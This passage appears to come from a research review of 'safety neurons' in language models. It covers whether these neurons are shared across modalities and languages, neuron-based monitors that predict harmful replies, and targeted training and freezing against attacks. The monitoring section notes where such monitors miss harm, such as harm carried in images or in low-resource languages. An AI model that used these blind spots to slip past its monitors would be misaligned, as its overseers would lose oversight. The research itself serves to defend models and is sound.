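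Whether safety neurons are shared across kinds of input is also unsettled. *SafeNexus* (2026) defines universal safety neurons as those that its contrasts select in every modality. Li, Zhang and colleagues required each neuron to have a measurable effect on refusal, and found at most nine such neurons for harmful images in any model. Disrupting them had little consistent effect on new images. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) found that amplifying neurons selected with English prompts reduced harmful replies in other languages too. However, the neurons selected for languages with little training data overlapped only weakly with the English ones.

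### Monitoring and targeted training

A monitor can be useful even if nobody knows why its neurons respond. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on safety neurons to predict, before the model replied, whether the reply would be harmful. Its accuracy averaged 79.4% on prompt datasets not used in training. At that accuracy, most alarms would be false wherever harmful replies are rare. If the neurons respond partly to dangerous-sounding words, the false alarms would also fall mostly on people with legitimate questions about subjects such as poisons or computer security.

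A monitor can also be used to decide when to intervene. When Zhao and colleagues held Tripwire's neurons at their harmful values only for requests that a detector had flagged, Llama-3.1-8B refused 3.1% of ordinary questions instead of 31.3%, and the attack success rate was still only 0.5%. But low activity in the safety neurons does not show that a reply is safe. The harm may be in an image, in a language whose safety neurons lie elsewhere, or of a kind the model does not recognise.

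Locating the neurons may matter less for targeted training than one would expect. Behrouzi and colleagues trained only the neurons selected by their probe and lowered the average attack success rate in text-only models from 44.5% to 1.1%. Shi and colleagues also trained a random set of neurons. The table shows the attack success rates in Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Neurons trained | Harm mainly in image | Harm mainly in text |
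|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 19.6% |
| Random, same layers | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Selected | 6.2% | 5.5% |

Training random neurons gave 94% of the improvement in the first column and 87% in the second, so these results do not support Shi and colleagues' description of the selected neurons as "irreplaceable" targets. Training the selected neurons did little harm to other behaviour. The model still answered 98% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones. In another model, LLaVA, training only the selected neurons raised the score for questions about images from 47.1 to 51.0, while a common training method that changes more weights lowered it to 30.0. It is unclear whether this benefit comes from choosing the right neurons or from changing so few weights, because there are no general scores for the models in which random neurons were trained.

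Developers might also freeze a located set of neurons so that later training cannot weaken it. Li, Su and colleagues cite two groups who found that this preserves safety and one who found that it does not. They suggest that freezing the set may not be enough because other neurons could take over its function.
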